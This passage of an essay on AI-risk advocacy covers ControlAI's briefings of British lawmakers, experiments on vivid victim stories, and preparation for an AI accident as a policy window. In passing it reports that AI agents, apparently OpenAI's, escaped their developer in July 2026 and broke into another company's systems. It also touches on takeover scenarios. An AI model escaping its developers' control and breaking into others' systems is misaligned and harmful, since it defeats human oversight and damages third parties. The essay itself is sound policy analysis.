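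Extinction messages have also had some success with politicians. The campaign group ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians without an introduction in December 2024. Its staff brief them one at a time on the risk of extinction and ask them to publicly support binding regulation. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation, the group reported 125 supporters from several parties by 5 May 2026.

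ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80% to 85% of these politicians knew little about AI beyond using chatbots for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. The group was therefore not briefing experts who already shared its view. This fits David Krueger's view that many people are unconcerned about AI risk because they have not looked into it.

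The figure of 125 still needs some care, because politicians who agree to meet a stranger about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. There was no comparison group, and some of those who signed might have done so without a briefing. The statement is also easy to sign. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* shows that it attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. Signatories also praise specialised AI for science and medicine, and ask the government to keep a promise it has already made. A politician could support all of that and still vote against a costly bill.

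Other groups are trying to spread the same message through people the public already follows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where creators of videos about romance novels, climate change and technology got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. This approach has some support from election studies, which have found since the 1940s that people take many of their opinions from trusted members of their own communities. But someone who follows a creator for romance novels may trust that creator only on books, and there is little evidence yet on how such videos change views of AI.

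### Making future dangers vivid

Part of the problem with extinction is that nobody can name its victims, whereas people who worry about a child harmed by a chatbot can picture the child. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, noted a widespread belief that people will spend more to save a particular person than an unknown one, but found that nobody had tested why.

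*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that tested whether this applies to AI. The researchers wrote short stories about four kinds of danger: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics about the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

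Every story raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the scale. The difference was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.016), but it is so small that an advocate would hardly notice it in a single audience. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. Vividness is therefore the most likely explanation, but the researchers did not vary it by itself, so something that accompanies it could be responsible.

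The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in the future. The others came from news reports. An imagined victim can therefore move people at least as much as real ones. This is encouraging for advocates, but it also shows how easily the method could mislead.

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a story about an AI takeover depends on six details, and each has a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Listeners who find the story convincing may not notice this, and those who do may dismiss the general danger along with the story. A reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* on LessWrong similarly suspected that very specific accounts of extinction backfire. Concern is also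 a poor measure of success if people are worried about something false. Another reader accepted vivid communication only if it leaves people with a correct understanding of the problem.

There is also evidence that vivid messages change feelings without changing what people do. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the future. Some letters were written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations. If letters written as if by a parent's own child didn't detectably raise donations, a story about a stranger and a nerve agent may not either.

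Advocates sometimes try to make danger seem close by giving an early date for it. In an experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were given no date. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date. Giving an early date therefore seems to gain advocates little, and they lose credibility if the date is wrong.

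Advocates can make a danger vivid without inventing anything. In research on climate change by Rachit Dubey, people felt more urgency when they learned whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a curve of rising temperatures. People get used to a slow rise, but a yes or no shows them that something has changed. Advocates could use the same approach by asking whether AI agents have ever escaped from their developer and broken into another company's systems. The answer has been yes since July 2026, which is easier to grasp than a chart of test scores.

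### Preparing for the next crisis

The first three approaches are meant to change minds before anything terrible happens. The fourth is to prepare for an accident that may happen anyway, and that may give advocates a brief chance to get laws passed. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a chance a policy window. It can close before anyone has a workable proposal ready.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Within five months governments had agreed two binding treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with nuclear experts and treaty drafters on its staff and the Soviet Union among its members.

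Seven years before Chernobyl, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced no treaty, since very little radiation escaped and none of the damage crossed a border. But it led American nuclear companies to set up a body that inspected plants and compared their safety records, and after Chernobyl that body became the model for an international one. A small accident can therefore be useful without changing many minds, if people use it to build something that will be needed after a larger one. AI has no body with comparable expertise and authority, which makes a quick international response less likely.

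Advocates who plan for an AI accident have begun to list what they would need. The table gives examples of how they could prepare.

| What to prepare | What it could consist of | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A draft law | A bill that lets a regulator suspend a model while investigators examine it | Legislators pass whatever is easiest |
| Spokespeople | Scientists with no ties to AI companies, and politicians from both main parties, who have agreed to speak | The company responsible gives the first explanation |
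| Agreed facts | A short account of the failures experts had expected, and of what would prove that AI was to blame | Advocates contradict each other or blame AI wrongly |
| Records | A legal duty for companies to keep logs and report incidents | Nobody can establish the cause |

Some of this already exists. The three federal proposals of late 2026 are draft laws, and California requires the largest developers to report certain incidents. But a bill prepared in advance would also need to fix known gaps, such as California's rule that a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

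Records of AI use matter because, without them, people may be unable to tell that AI contributed to a disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that somebody starts with help from AI. The virus might show no sign of that help, and the only proof could be the criminal's conversations with a chatbot. The company may have deleted those conversations, may never have recognised them as dangerous, or may prefer to hide them. People still argue about the origin of COVID-19, and an AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to explain.

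People who plan for accidents consider the first three days very important, because early explanations tend to stick. If reporters describe an accident as one company's mistake, advocates will find it hard to present it later as a problem with AI development in general. This is partly Holly Elmore's point about needing an interpretation in advance. But investigators often need months to find a cause. Suppose advocates always blame AI at once, with a one-in-four chance of being wrong each time. After four accidents, the chance that they have made at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. They would do better to prepare statements that are sound whatever the cause, such as a demand that the company give its records to an independent investigator.

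A hurried response can also be worse than none. If armed robots put down a protest, people may blame the police or the robots' manufacturer and ignore the companies developing the AI. After a cyberattack, governments may pay those same companies for better AI defences. If governments see an accident as proof of AI's power, they may speed up their own programmes and make them secret. A strict national law could hold back the most careful developers while careless ones abroad carry on. If hospitals and banks already depend on the system that failed, officials will be tempted to patch it and keep it running.

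If Anyone Builds It, the website of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two precedents for how governments might respond to a small AI disaster. The first is COVID-19. Some experts had warned for years that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Whatever its real origin, COVID-19 seemed the perfect occasion to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, yet such research has mostly continued and the subject has become more partisan. The second is the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them the opportunity, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think prepared politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

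The Iraq war is good evidence that preparation works, but it is a troubling model for advocates. Its planners won support for the war by tying it to the September 11 attacks, which had little to do with Iraq. If advocates used a fatal accident with a hospital scheduling program to demand a ban on superintelligence, critics could fairly accuse them of doing the same. A law prepared in advance should address the accident that happened, even if it also covers worse ones.

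### What these strategies can cost

John Sherman, former head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, once said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore first replies to such hopes with "Awful". She points out that she is trying to prevent disasters.

Hoping for an accident also does practical harm. People who need an accident to prove them right are tempted to treat every minor fault as one, and each exaggeration makes the public less likely to listen to the next warning. Someone who believed that only deaths would bring regulation might even hesitate to report a dangerous flaw. Advocates can plan for an accident without hoping for one. They can draft an emergency law while trying to prevent the accident that would make it necessary, just as fire brigades train for fires and also inspect wiring.

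Leading with present harms raises a different moral problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls one teenager's suicide tragic, but also discusses his death as an opportunity for communicators and says such a story strikes "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". A bereaved parent might be horrified to read that. The parent may want chatbots to stop encouraging suicidal children, while a campaigner who tells the story may mainly want a regulator strong enough to control superintelligence.

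Families and campaigners can work for the same law without anyone being used, provided that the campaigners are open about their larger aim and would support the narrow law for its own sake. Families should also decide whether and how campaigners tell their stories. The mother who campaigned for California's chatbot law spoke for herself. A group that used her son's story in a fundraising letter about extinction would be much harder to defend.

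Even honest allies may want incompatible things. Parents may want age limits for chatbots, illustrators may want payment for their work, and advocates may want to stop the development of more capable models. For example, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's own campaign in Britain, complained that the country was "being left behind when it comes to AI development" and depended completely on American and Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). A politician moved by that argument might vote for more British AI research, which many advocates would see as adding another competitor to a dangerous race.

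A coalition like this lasts longest if it focuses on measures its members want for different reasons. Independent testing could reassure both parents worried about chatbots and advocates worried about weapons. Far fewer members would want a pause on development. Some may also leave once they get the narrow law they joined to pass.

A campaign's choice of whom to recruit can also deepen the split between the parties. Seismic divided the people in its five-country survey into 20 groups by their attitudes, and picked out the groups that were both worried about AI and likely to act. One of the two it thought most promising, the "World Guardians", represents about 31 million people. They vote, sign petitions, worry about future generations and lean socially progressive, and 60% of them think AI has too little regulation. A campaign that recruited mainly from this group would grow quickly, but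 it might convince American conservatives that fear of AI is a progressive cause. Messages about children or weapons may build a movement more slowly, but with less risk of deepening the partisan split.

The last problem is that even accurate forecasts can make advocates look wrong. Suppose an advocate correctly believes that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe each year. The chance of five years without one is still 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the advocate would more likely than not face an audience that had heard five years of warnings and seen no catastrophe. Critics may also judge a whole scenario by its earliest date, as Steven Pinker did with *AI 2027*. Advocates can limit the damage by publishing probabilities alongside dates and by saying beforehand what would make them less worried. This won't fully protect them, because headlines seldom include the probabilities.

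### Which approach suits which audience

The strategies were mostly tested on different people, so the evidence supports different choices for experts, the public and legislators.

| Audience | Approach with the best support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Detailed argument about extinction, with test results that bear on their objections | Moderate on what they say would move them, weak on whether it does |
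| The public | Present harms first, then real incidents, then future risks | Moderate that jobs and children appeal most, weak that this leads to laws on distant risks |
| Legislators | Private briefings before a crisis and a bill ready for use during one | Moderate from history, weak from AI itself |

Experts are the audience least likely to respond to a story about one victim. Many of them doubt that AI could do what advocates predict, and such a story doesn't address that doubt. The sceptical forecasters said that a finding of dangerous abilities in AI would raise their estimates about tenfold, so advocates might persuade more experts by funding independent tests than by writing better messages. It also makes sense to talk openly about extinction with experts, because they can't examine an argument that advocates keep to themselves. A single lecture probably won't change much. *Views on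 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at Harvard, the share who called extinction risk from AI a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, and that those who said they were experts did not raise their estimates.

When advocates address the public, the order of topics probably matters more than which topics they choose. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give advocates no reason to hide their fear of extinction, and hiding it could look dishonest later. But the message tests suggest that few people will act on that fear alone. A speaker at a parents' meeting could begin with chatbots and children, then explain how OpenAI's agents escaped, and finally say what worries researchers about more capable systems. Vivid examples can help at each stage, though the measured benefit is small. None of the studies followed people long enough to see whether they changed their votes.

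Legislators have more power than either group but very little time. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Legislators can't be expected to write a law on advanced AI in the week after an accident. ControlAI's record suggests that many will listen to a briefing on extinction risk before an accident happens. The drug law and the Chernobyl treaties suggest that afterwards they will turn to whatever text and experts are already available.
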